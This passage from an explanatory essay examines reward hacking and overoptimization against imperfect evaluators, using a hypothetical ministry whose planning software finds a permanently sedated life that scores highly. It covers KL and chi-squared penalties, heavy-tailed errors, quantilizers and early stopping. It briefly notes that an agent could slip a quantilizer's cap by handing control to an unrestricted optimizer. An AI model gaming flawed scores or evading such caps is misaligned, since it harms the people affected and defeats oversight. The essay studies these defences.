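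An evaluator can have far less to learn when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, because it only has to learn the weights. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies this case. With d features and n comparisons, the evaluator's error shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), which doesn't depend on the number of options. If the wellbeing of a life were a weighted sum of 50 features, the ministry could learn the weights from the same number of comparisons whether its software had a thousand plans to choose from or 10^365.

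But the comparisons have to cover the features that matter. If nobody in the records takes sedatives permanently, even a million comparisons may leave the weight on sedation undetermined. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with only four options in which picking the option with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons there are. If options are marked down when the comparisons barely cover their features, the loss in this case shrinks as the data grow. With such a markdown, the data only have to cover the features of a good option, which is a much weaker requirement than covering those of every option.

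The features also have to be right. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, analyse features whose best weighted sum is wrong by up to ε on any option. They prove that a learner can estimate every option to within

ε(1 + √(2d))

by finding out the exact values of about 4d log log d + 16 well-chosen options. Suppose the ministry has 50 features whose best weighted sum is never more than one point off. Fewer than 300 lives would then be enough to score every possible life to within 11 points. A bad life, with a true value below 40, would always score below 51, and a good one, above 70, would always score at least 59. As long as a good life was within reach, the classifier would have full coverage, and the panels would have rated fewer than 300 lives.

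This is a strong argument that an evaluator doesn't have to examine options one by one. But the ministry would already need features that are accurate on every life the software can reach, including those that nobody has led. If the features include survey answers but not sedation, the weighted sum could be off by 92 points on life D. The ministry would also have to choose the 300 lives for how informative they are, and these are likely to be extreme cases that rarely appear in its records.

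Lattimore and colleagues also show that a more precise search, for an option whose value is within a small multiple of ε of the best, can require checking nearly all the options. This is consistent with learned models' good results in ordinary tests, which measure the average error rather than the largest one. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) proves that if a learning algorithm has the best possible guarantees for exactly linear rewards, then on some problem with a few nonlinear exceptions, its total lost reward will grow in proportion to the number of choices it makes.

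Most learned evaluators are neural networks, and a small number of features is less reassuring for them. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, study a measure of how many options in a row can have values that a learner can't predict from the earlier ones. For functions built from ReLUs, a common component of neural networks, this measure can be exponentially larger than the number of dimensions needed to represent the function. A ReLU outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, so data from below the threshold may not show what happens above it. *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes rewards that a small two-layer network can represent but that one standard type of search needs exponentially many trials to learn. These are worst cases, and other methods may avoid them, but they show that human values could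 have a compact description and still be hard to learn from examples.

### Sorting outcomes into groups

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence is a limitation of their theorem, and they partly address it. Suppose all outcomes fall into known groups, where outcomes in the same group have the same true value and the values of different groups are independent. A judge who rates one outcome then knows the value of its whole group. The theorem still holds, except that *a* is now the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about *some* outcome in a given group.

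An agent can reach a group more easily than a particular outcome in it, so the bound gets weaker. How much weaker depends on whether the outcomes in a group become attainable together. Marklund and colleagues consider a deterministic environment in which an agent that can bring about one outcome in a group can bring about all of them. The group is then no easier to reach than any of its members, and the bound remains at 2.3 million bits in the example.

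Suppose instead that each outcome in a group is attainable independently, still with a probability of one in a million. If a group has a million members, the chance that at least one of them is attainable is 63%. The bound falls from 2.3 million bits to less than 4. The theorem would then give no reason to think that a safe objective needs many bits, though it wouldn't prove that 4 bits are enough.

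Many of the ministry's records describe a life with close friends, steady work and good health, and differ only in details such as whether the person catches a cold on 3 March or a day later. The ministry can't control such details, so its chance of bringing about any particular record is tiny, but its chance of bringing about one of these records may be high. Attainability is low here only because the records include details that don't affect how good the life is, and sorting the records into groups removes most of the problem.

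Other obstacles affect a whole group at once. If a good life for someone with a certain disease depends on a drug that may never exist, either many of the records in that group are attainable or none are. Marklund and colleagues assume that similar outcomes are about equally attainable, which is reasonable for obstacles of this kind. To show that a safe objective must still contain a prohibitive number of bits, they would need to show that such obstacles make even the most attainable group very hard to reach. They do not estimate how hard it is to reach.

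The reply also makes the evaluator's task too easy by assuming that the groups are known in advance. A real classifier has to learn which lives belong together, and its worst mistakes can come from putting a life in the wrong group. If it groups life D with the lives of contented people because the survey answers match, every accurate rating of a contented person makes it more confident about D. The theorem's bit count covers only the value of each group and omits the information needed to learn where the groups begin and end.

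## Penalties for departing from trusted behaviour

If nobody can make an evaluator right about every reachable option, people can instead keep the optimizer near options on which they have tested the evaluator. *Regularization* does this by subtracting from the score a penalty for distance from the reference distribution. The ministry's software would then propose an unusual life only if its score were high enough to outweigh the penalty.

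### The KL penalty

Developers of language models usually measure the distance by KL divergence and use the model as it was before reinforcement learning as the reference. With p for the optimizer's distribution, q for the reference and U for the score, the optimizer maximises

average score under p − λ × KL(p‖q),

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The solution is

p\*(x) = q(x) exp(U(x)/λ) / Z,

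where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute p\* into the definition of KL divergence. The objective becomes λ log Z − λ × KL(p‖p\*). Only the last term depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals p\*.

The optimizer therefore keeps the reference distribution but reweights each option by the exponential of its score. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in image generators, derives the relative odds of two options:

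p\*(x)/p\*(y) = q(x)/q(y) × exp((U(x) − U(y))/λ).

A modest reduction in the penalty can turn a rare exploit into the usual result. Suppose lives like A, which score 88, make up a tenth of ordinary lives, and the sedated life D, which scores 97, is one in a billion. With λ = 0.6 points per nat, the software proposes D about 3% as often as lives like A, but with λ = 0.4 it proposes D 59 times as often.

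Testing the evaluator on ordinary options may not reveal this. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which good outputs have a true value of 0 and bad ones −1, but an automated judge scores the bad ones higher. If the judge gives bad outputs 1 and good ones 0, and one output in a thousand is bad, the judge's mean squared error on ordinary outputs is only 0.004. Yet the penalised optimum produces bad outputs 13% of the time with λ = 0.2 and 96% with λ = 0.1.

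### How common a rare exploit can become

Instead of choosing λ, developers can set a budget K, in nats, that the KL divergence must not exceed. Let e be the exploit's probability in the reference distribution and P its probability after optimization. The budget limits P as follows:

1. Sort all options into two groups, the exploit and everything else. Grouping options never increases the KL divergence, so K is at least P log(P/e) + (1 − P) log((1 − P)/(1 − e)).
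2. This expression is at least P log(1/e) − log 2, because the uncertainty in a choice between two outcomes is at most log 2.
3. Therefore P ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/e).

For an exploit with a reference probability of one in a billion and a budget of 2 nats, the formula gives 13%, and solving the expression in step 1 exactly gives about 11%. The optimizer can make the exploit more than a hundred million times as common because KL divergence averages the *logarithm* of this factor. The logarithm is only about 18.5, and it has a weight of only 11% in the average.

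Best-of-19 sampling also has a KL divergence of about 2 nats, but it can make an exploit at most 19 times as common. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that an optimizer leaves rare options rare.

The 11% is a worst case, because an optimizer may raise its average score more by using its KL budget on other changes. Suppose the scores of ordinary lives are roughly normal, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. If the ministry's software uses 2 nats on ordinary improvements, the average score rises to 80. The corresponding λ is 5 points per nat, and at that weight life D becomes about 220 times as common, or one in 4.5 million. But if the classifier had no ceiling and gave D a score of 200, the software would maximize its average score with the same 2 nats by proposing D about 7% of the time. How well a KL penalty works therefore depends on how high the evaluator's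 rarest mistakes can score.

### Light and heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) make this dependence precise in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the score as true value plus an error, and ask how quickly extreme scores become rare. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential exp(−tx) with t > 0. Otherwise its tail is *light*. Normal distributions have light tails, and financial returns have heavy ones.

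Suppose scores have a heavy tail and exceed t with probability 1/t³, so one option in a billion scores above 1,000. An optimizer that raises the share of such options to 1% increases its average score by about 15 and incurs a penalty of 0.15 nats. If it instead produced scores above a million once in 100,000 tries, its average score would again rise by about 15, but the penalty would be only 0.0003 nats. With the light tail exp(−t), the same strategy incurs a penalty of about 10 nats for a gain of 10, however high the scores it targets.

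Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, some distribution has an average score as high as we like and a KL divergence from the reference as low as we like. An optimizer with this distribution behaves almost exactly like the reference, apart from an occasional output with an enormous score. If true value has a light tail, its average stays at about the reference level despite the high average score. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart". They don't claim that training must produce such a distribution, since many others also score very well and the result depends on how training proceeds.

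The penalty works much better if the error has a light tail and is independent of true value. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the penalised optimum reweights true value by exp(V/λ), just as it would if the evaluator made no errors. The errors account for part of the KL divergence but don't shift the optimizer towards worse options. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, average true value rises without limit as λ falls towards zero, provided true value itself has no upper limit.

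Independence is a strong assumption, and light tails are not enough without it. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value follows a standard normal distribution. The evaluator adds noise with a variance of 4 to options with true values between −1 and 1, and scores all other options correctly. Its scores are right on average at every level of true value, but almost all the very high scores go to options in that range. Kwa and colleagues say that average true value approaches 0 as selection gets harder. A direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because the better options in that range reach a high score more easily. With either limit, harder selection eventually stops improving average true value.

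The ministry's classifier has a similar problem. Its scores stop at 100, so they can't have a heavy tail, but its large errors fall on bad lives, such as life D. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence between error and true value also explains why Gao and colleagues saw true value fall under reward models whose tails may have been light.

### Measurements of reward-model tails

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked approximately normal, as did the OpenAssistant model's scores for random tokens. An outlier made Starling's scores for random tokens harder to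 interpret, but they were still consistent with a light tail.

Random samples can easily miss extremes, so the researchers also ran a gradient-guided search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, and Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. This is evidence that the reward model has no exploits that yield enormous reward for little divergence, but a stronger search might find some among the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. The researchers also measured only the tail of the scores and had to infer the tail of the errors from it.

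Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, likewise describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To see what a heavier tail would do, they raised the size of each reward to a power of up to 10, keeping its sign. At the eighth power, a reward of 2 becomes 256, while the ranking of answers stays the same. They then trained a language model on these rewards and scored its answers with a stronger reward model. With a KL penalty, the score rose and then collapsed. With penalties that are harsher on large probability ratios, it rose and levelled off.

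They then let a language model attack a reward model by feeding it token IDs that didn't have to form meaningful text. Under a KL penalty, the attack produced rewards with a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. So a reward model can look light-tailed on ordinary text but heavier-tailed on what an optimizer finds. But the attack was artificial, because the reward model never received the prompt, and the token IDs it did receive came from a different model's vocabulary.

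In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated reward tails separately for 500 prompts and found that they ranged from light to heavy. This doesn't contradict the other measurements, because their rewards have a maximum and by a "heavy tail" they mean that many answers score close to it.

Capping a score rules out the failure that Kwa and colleagues prove, but it can cause other problems. They give the example of a stock-trading agent rewarded for profit, with the reward capped in both directions. The agent then has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

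### The chi-squared penalty

Another remedy is to change the measure of distance. The *chi-squared divergence* is

χ²(p‖q) = Σ p(x)²/q(x) − 1.

It averages the probability ratio p(x)/q(x) itself, where KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio. Making a rare option a million times as common therefore costs far more. If we group the options as before, the divergence is at least (P − e)²/(e(1 − e)), so

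P ≤ e + √(e(1 − e)χ²).

KL divergence is never more than log(1 + χ²), a bound that Zhang and colleagues cite. A chi-squared divergence of 6.4 therefore keeps the KL divergence to about 2 nats or less, which allows a fair comparison with a KL budget of 2 nats.

| Exploit's reference probability | Highest probability with KL of 2 nats | Highest probability with χ² of 6.4 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 39% | 8% |
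| One in a million | 18% | 0.25% |
| One in a billion | 11% | 0.008% |
| One in a trillion | 8% | 0.00025% |

Under the KL limit, an exploit's rarity provides little protection. Under the chi-squared limit, an exploit that starts out a million times rarer than another can become at most a thousandth as common as the other. If the ministry drew a separate plan for each of fifty million people, the one-in-a-billion exploit could ruin about 5.7 million lives under the KL limit and 4,000 under the chi-squared limit. Even 4,000 is far more than the 0.05 expected without optimization.

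Chi-squared divergence also closes the heavy-tailed loophole in the example above. Moving 1% of the probability to scores above 1,000 incurred a penalty of only 0.15 nats, but it gives a chi-squared divergence of 100,000. Moving it to scores above a million raises the divergence to 100 million, so pursuing more extreme scores brings a larger penalty instead of a smaller one.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee that needs neither light tails nor independent errors. They assume only that score and true value have a positive correlation r under the reference behaviour. Let ΔU and ΔV be the rises in average score and average true value, each measured in standard deviations under the reference. Then

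ΔV ≥ (ΔU − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

We can split the score into a part that follows true value and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Moving a chi-squared distance of χ² from the trusted behaviour can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder can therefore raise the average score by at most √(1 − r²) · √χ², and any rise beyond that must come from true value.

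Suppose r is 0.7, as for the ministry's noisy classifier, and the software raises the average score by 0.9 standard deviations at a chi-squared distance of 1. True value must then rise by at least 0.27 standard deviations. At a distance of 6.4, the score would have to rise by more than 1.8 standard deviations to guarantee any improvement, but if scores are normally distributed, it can rise by at most about 1.7. The theorem therefore guarantees improvement only for fairly small departures from the reference, though true value may still improve with larger ones.

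### Experiments in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties on five tasks in which optimizing a plausible proxy does harm. In a traffic simulation, for example, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. Self-driving cars trained on the proxy blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved quickly while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

The researchers varied both the measure of distance and what it compared. The usual penalty for language models compares *actions*, or what the system does in each situation, while the alternative compares *occupancy*, or how often the system ends up in each situation. In the simulation of diabetes treatment, a controller that gave slightly less insulin than the reference at each step stayed close to it in actions, but its patients' glucose gradually drifted far outside the healthy range, which a comparison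 of occupancy captures.

The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs, using the best weight for each type of penalty. For occupancy, it shows the better of two versions, one that counts situations alone and one that counts situations together with actions.

| Task | Reference behaviour | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
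|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.07 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented most of the damage. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, most of the improvement came from penalizing differences in occupancy instead of actions, and KL did slightly better than chi-squared in the pandemic task. Chi-squared had a clear advantage only in the small tomato-watering world. In the fifth task, training a language model, penalties on actions and occupancy are equivalent. The true reward in that task, measured with a larger reward model, was 16.37 for the reference, 9.16 without a penalty, 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with chi-squared.

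These gaps between KL and chi-squared are much smaller than the gap between 11% and 0.008%. The experiments measured average reward over a few runs, which does not test for one-in-a-billion exploits. The researchers also chose each penalty's best weight using the true reward, which the ministry could not do. But chi-squared tended to work over a wider range of weights, which may matter more in practice than its slightly better peak performance.

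### Pessimistic selection

Another form of caution is to lower the scores of options for which the evaluator has little evidence, as Zhu and colleagues do. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to choosing among sampled answers in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They assume that the evaluator's root-mean-square error on reference options, s, is known. If the optimizer moves a chi-squared distance of χ² from the reference, the options it chooses are overrated by at most s√(1 + χ²) on average. Subtracting that amount from the average score gives a lower limit on average true value. A chi-squared penalty steers the optimizer towards options for which this lower limit is high.

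Their method works as follows:

1. Draw N options from the reference distribution and score them.
2. Find the threshold c at which the weights max(0, (score − c)/λ) average 1.
3. Draw new options and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight.

The weight rises linearly with the score, whereas a KL penalty makes it rise exponentially. An exploit with a very high score therefore gets only a moderately higher chance of selection. For a fixed λ, drawing more options can't push the result below the guaranteed level, while best-of-n can keep getting worse. When Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the pessimistic method kept its gains.

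With the best choice of λ, the method is guaranteed to come within a constant times s√C of any good behaviour we would like to match. C measures how far that behaviour is from the reference. It is how many times more often the good behaviour produces an option than the reference does, averaged over the options that the good behaviour produces. Huang and colleagues call a low C good "coverage", by which they mean that the reference distribution contains enough good options, not that the evaluator judges all reachable options correctly.

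Suppose the ministry wants its plans to match the best 1% of ordinary lives, so C is 100, and the classifier's typical error on ordinary lives, s, is 4 points. Then s√C is 40 points. Huang and colleagues also prove that in the worst case every method falls short by at least a quarter of s√C, which is 10 points here, however many options it draws. If almost nobody leads the lives worth matching, C is so large that the guarantee is useless.

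Within these limits, pessimism benefits more from an improved evaluator than best-of-n does. If s falls to a thousandth, pessimism's guaranteed shortfall also falls to a thousandth, while best-of-n's may fall only to about a hundredth, even with the best n. In some cases, no weight lets a KL penalty match the pessimistic guarantee. But the ministry would have to estimate s and C to find the ideal λ.

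### The gains a penalty gives up

A penalty also holds back good options, because the formulas for p\* and for the limits on P contain an option's score and its reference probability, but not its true value. If a one-in-a-billion life were wonderful and the classifier correctly scored it 97, a penalty would suppress it exactly as much as it suppresses life D. The ministry wanted a search to find better lives than people already lead, but a strong penalty rules those lives out.

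The improvement lost to a penalty varies a great deal between tasks. The best penalised system achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the glucose task and about 21% in the pandemic task. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did little more for true value than stopping training early.

Hsu and colleagues compared selection methods on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with up to 1,024 sampled answers. Best-of-n often ended in overoptimization, while the pessimistic method of Huang and colleagues levelled off early and missed available gains. A method that adjusted the level of caution for each prompt reached higher peaks than the pessimistic one, without a decline like best-of-n's. It set that level from the pattern of the highest scores, but scores alone don't show whether the answers that received them are good.

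### When the reference is not safe

A penalty also protects people only if the reference behaviour is acceptable. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as doing worse than the reference, and their theorem guarantees improvement over it. If the reference were ordinary life and most ordinary lives were lonely, a system could improve on the reference, avoid reward hacking by this definition, and still plan lonely lives.

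The choice of reference affects rare exploits as well, because permanent sedation occurs in one in a billion actual lives but in one in a thousand of the planning software's drafts. If the ministry uses actual lives as the reference, a chi-squared limit of 6.4 keeps sedation below 0.008%. If it uses the drafts as the reference, the same limit allows up to 8%, and a KL limit of 2 nats allows up to 39%.

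Even a safe reference can become unsafe if developers keep replacing it. Suppose the ministry begins with actual lives, applies the chi-squared limit of 6.4, and then makes each round's plans the reference for the next. The highest possible share of sedated lives is 0.008% after the first round, about 2% after the second and about 40% after the third, even though every round stays within the limit.

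## Restricting the options the optimizer can search

An evaluator only has to be right about the options that the optimizer can choose. The ministry could therefore limit its planning software instead of improving the classifier. It could shrink the set of options, so that the software can't choose anything outside the set. It could also cap how much more likely the search may make any option, so that rare options stay fairly rare. Or it could stop the search early, though this wouldn't rule out any options.

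### A short list of options

Suppose doctors and social workers write 200 care plans, and the classifier only chooses which plan each person gets. At half an hour per plan, a panel can read them all in 100 hours and remove any that could do serious harm. The classifier may still give people the wrong plan, but it can't give anyone permanent sedation, however highly it would score the result. If the software designs lives freely, a panel can read only a tiny fraction of the 10^365 possible plans for a single year.

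The panel can read all 200 plans and still not know how each one will affect each person. With fifty million people, there are ten billion pairings of person and plan, and a plan that suits almost everyone may harm someone with a rare disease. Plans can also interact. If the ministry picks a new plan for a person every month for ten years, there are 200^120, or about 10^276, possible sequences, and some may combine drugs that are harmless only when taken separately. So a short list protects people best when the effects of each choice depend little on the other choices.

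Turner has argued that real agents already work from short lists of plans. He says he considers at most three plans in most planning sessions, and that most of the selection happens earlier, through the habits of thought that bring those plans to mind. Shah replied that a short list doesn't make an agent safe by itself, because the process that generated the plans presumably wasn't random and may have selected for the wrong thing.

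The ministry's numbers support Shah. Suppose one draft in 2^20, or about a million, is an exploit, and exploits outscore everything else. If the software drafts 200 plans at random, the list has about a 0.02% chance of containing an exploit. If it drafts 2^20 plans and lists the 200 with the highest scores, the chance is 63%, and the classifier will rank the exploit first. Both lists have 200 entries, but the second is more than 3,000 times as likely to contain an exploit.

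The doctors' list avoids this problem because they wrote it without trying to get high scores from the classifier. If the ministry started paying them for high-scoring plans, their list would become the product of a search too.

### A cap on every option's probability

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* limits the search without a list. It sorts options by score, takes the top fraction q of the reference distribution, and draws one at random from that fraction in proportion to the reference probabilities. With q = 0.1, it picks at random from the top tenth. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's 2016 workshop paper, describes a quantilizer based on human actions as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

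Let D(x) be an option's probability in the reference distribution and Q(x) its probability under the quantilizer. The cap follows directly from the definition:

1. Options below the cut-off have Q(x) = 0.
2. Options above it keep their relative frequencies. Together they made up at most a fraction q of the reference, so the quantilizer divides their probabilities by q, which gives Q(x) = D(x)/q.
3. If an option straddles the cut-off, only part of its probability counts, so Q(x) is at most D(x)/q.

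No option therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Adding up the inequality over all exploits shows that their total probability also rises by a factor of at most 1/q. If exploits make up 2^−20 of the reference and q is 2^−10, the quantilizer picks one with probability at most

2^−20 / 2^−10 = 2^−10, or about 0.1%.

Whether the exploits score 97 or a trillion doesn't matter, because the quantilizer uses scores only to determine which options fall in the top fraction. A KL limit of 10 bits, equal to this quantilizer's divergence, would allow exploits up to 55% of the time, and a chi-squared limit set the same way would allow about 3%. Best-of-1,024 has the same cap as the quantilizer.

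The cap also limits harm that nobody has thought to measure. Suppose each option does some amount of harm, zero or more. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by that amount and summing over the options shows that the quantilizer's average harm is at most 1/q times the average harm of drawing from the reference, or 100 times for q = 0.01. Taylor proved that no other strategy with this guarantee gets a higher average score. If a strategy made some option more than 1/q times as likely as the reference does, the guarantee would fail when all the harm came from that option. Every strategy with the guarantee must therefore respect the cap, and the highest average score under the cap comes from giving the best-scoring options as much probability as it allows, starting with the best.

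This is an exception to the need for full coverage. If harmful plans are rare enough in the reference, the bound holds however wrong the classifier is about any plan.

### When the reference contains hidden harm

The same multiplication hurts the ministry if harmful plans are not rare. One in a thousand of the planning software's drafts involves permanent sedation. If the reference is these drafts and q is 2^−10, or one in 1,024, sedated lives fill the top fraction and the quantilizer proposes nothing else. Best-of-1,024 would propose them 64% of the time. If the reference is actual lives, where sedation occurs once in a billion, the quantilizer would propose it about once in a million times, or for about 51 of fifty million people.

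Using actual lives is hard, though. The ministry has 100,000 records, and the top 1/1,024 of them covers about 98 people. To propose anything other than copies of those 98 lives, the ministry needs a program that generates new lives, with each kind appearing as often as it would among real people. Errors in that program can make exploits more common than they are in reality.

Milder errors also matter. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a version of Taylor's guarantee for scores that overrate ordinary options by k on average and never underrate any. The quantilizer's average true value is then at least its average score minus k/q. Suppose ordinary lives have a mean score of 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and the classifier overrates one life in a hundred by 50 points, so k is 0.5.

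| Share of lives drawn from | Average score | Largest possible hidden loss | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60.0 | 0.5 | 59.5 |
| Top 10% | 77.5 | 5 | 72.5 |
| Top 5% | 80.6 | 10 | 70.6 |
| Top 1% | 86.7 | 50 | 36.7 |

At 1%, every life in the top fraction could be one that the classifier overrates. The ministry does best with a q of about 0.1, but it can work this out only if it knows k, the average of errors that nobody has noticed. When the score rises slowly towards the top or k is large, plain imitation (drawing from the whole reference) has the best guarantee.

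The guarantee also needs a limit on how far the score can *underrate* options. Suppose ordinary plans have hidden effects on other people, with half doing 1,000 points of good and half doing 1,000 points of harm. These effects average to zero, so the reference looks safe, but if the high-scoring plans happen to come from the harmful half, a quantilizer keeps the harm and discards the good that balanced it. Taylor calls such hidden consequences butterfly effects. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee. If they can be arbitrarily good but only moderately bad, either imitation or ordinary maximization has a better guarantee than quantilizing.

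Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a car had to get out of a valley but was scored only on how far right it was. In another, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was scored on how far it leaned. In the third, a pinball player could collect points endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring games played by people. In all three tasks, reinforcement learning earned high scores but did worse than the quantilizers at the real task, and did badly overall.

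The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. For the hopping robot, learning from the top 1% of games worked much better than learning from all of them, but larger fractions helped little. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though one of those tasks, pinball, was the only one for which the theory offered a guarantee. Small samples may be part of the reason, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games. The networks also only approximated the quantilizer's distribution, so the cap didn't strictly apply to them.

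### Many choices in a row

A quantilizer's protection weakens if it makes many choices. Suppose the ministry's software plans one month at a time, with exploits at 2^−20 and q = 2^−10 as before. Each choice has about a 0.1% chance of being an exploit, so over ten years, or 120 choices, the chance of at least one exploit is about 11%. This is still no more than 1,024 times the risk of 120 ordinary draws.

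The cap fails when the harm comes from a combination of choices, because a sequence of T choices can become (1/q)^T times as likely. In Taylor's example, an agent plays two games. In each, it names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility, while the reference picks numbers at random. With q = 1/8, an agent that quantilizes each game separately always names two numbers above 0.875, so such pairs are 64 times as common as in the reference. An agent that treats the two games as one choice draws from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, so no pair becomes more than 8 times as common.

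The ministry can't simply assume that harms from separate choices add up. Taylor describes a case where that assumption would be disastrous. A trading program buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records the decisions as ones and zeros, and after a million of them it runs the file as a program. Some sequence of trades would start a hostile AI, even though each trade in it is ordinary. Taylor doesn't expect quantilizing each trade separately to produce that sequence, but a rule that checks each trade by itself would allow it.

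The ministry could restore the original guarantee by drafting whole ten-year plans and quantilizing once. If it chose month by month while keeping the overall cap at 1,024, each month's choice could make an option at most 1.06 times as likely. The software would then have to draw from the top 94% of options every month, so it would barely be searching. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to settings where each action changes the situation for the next, and shows that a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, which keeps larger problems from becoming impractically slow. The paper assumes that costs are independent, and the trading example shows how such an assumption can fail.

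An agent could also get around the cap by building an unrestricted optimizer and handing control to it. An agent that only wants a good enough score might well do this. MIRI answers that a quantilizer is unlikely to, as long as the reference distribution gives such plans very low probability. If one in a billion plans from that distribution hands over control, the cap limits a quantilizer with q = 2^−10 to doing so about once in a million times.

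### Stopping early and the "Goldilocks" theorem

Early stopping is the simplest restriction. It limits the number of steps, but developers also need to know how the optimizer searches to tell what it can find in those steps. A blind search that stops after scoring 1,000 plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding an exploit that makes up 2^−20 of the plans. A search guided by the score may need only 21 plans to find the same exploit.

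Marklund and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a score with very little information about true value can still be useful to a sufficiently restricted agent. Their theorem on the bits a safe objective must contain concerned an agent with no limits, but here the agent must stay close, in KL divergence, to the policies that would look best to somebody who knew nothing about the environment or the designer's values. For any positive number of bits, there is a score with at most that much information about true value, and a nonzero level of pressure, that let the agent do better on average than those uninformed policies. The researchers call this "Goldilocks' Law" because too much pressure is catastrophic and without any pressure the agent does no better.

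The proof uses a score equal to k times true value plus random noise. A small k means that the score contains little information.

1. The agent starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies.
2. Slight pressure makes each policy more likely in proportion to how far its score is above the average.
3. The average true value therefore changes at a rate equal to the covariance of score and true value, which measures how far the two rise and fall together.
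4. The noise is unrelated to true value, so on average it adds nothing. What remains is k times the variance of true value among the starting policies.
5. If some of those policies are really better than others, this variance is positive, so a small enough push improves the average.

The theorem requires finite sets of policies and outcomes, and a chance that the starting policies differ in true value. It doesn't establish how large the improvement is. Suppose there are two policies with true values of 1 and 0, k is 0.01, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the agent makes a policy e^0.1 times as likely for each extra point of score, the average true value rises from 0.5 to about 0.50025. The baseline may also be so low that a very slight improvement isn't useful, as when an untrained robot just lies on the floor.

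The theorem shows that a suitable score exists, but the developers' score may not be suitable. In the proof, the noise is unrelated to true value, so slight pressure must help. If a classifier rated the worse starting policies higher, slight pressure would do harm. The theorem also gives no method for finding the right level of pressure, even with a suitable score.

The ministry can't find the best number of drafts from the scores alone. That number was about 300 when one draft in 10,000 was flawed and about 2,500 when one in 100,000 was, but the scores look the same in both cases until a flawed plan turns up. The ministry could instead try out the winning plans and measure how people fare, but it could easily miss a decline. When one draft in 10,000 is flawed, a search through 1,000 drafts is already past the best number, yet there is a 14% chance that 20 such searches in a row produce no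 flawed plan.

### The discoveries that restriction rules out

People want strong optimizers because they hope for solutions nobody would otherwise find. Marklund and colleagues give the example of rewarding an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. Like a penalty, a cap holds back rare discoveries as much as rare exploits. If a new treatment appears in the reference with probability 2^−60, a quantilizer with q = 2^−10 proposes it with probability at most 2^−50. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizing reduces the benefits of AI systems smarter than humans as well as the risks. Marklund and colleagues call reducing risk without losing capability an important open problem.

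One reply is that many tasks don't need a discovery. *When to use quantilization* lists what would make a task suitable. Doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator must be enough, and people must have put everything important either into the score or into their own behaviour. The AI must not make rare, unnoticed benefits any rarer, and the score must rise steeply enough to make departing from imitation worthwhile. Assigning people to existing kinds of care might meet these conditions, but inventing a new kind would not.

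How much value a restriction gives up also depends on how good the best options are. In the ministry's example with ordinary noise and no flaw, the top 2^−10 of drafts have an average true value of 2.4 standard deviations, and the top 2^−20 have an average of 3.5. Being about a thousand times more selective raises the average by less than half, so a moderate restriction preserves most of the benefit if values are roughly normal. It could lose most of the benefit in a search for a cure for cancer, where a single rare option is worth far more than anything in the ordinary range.

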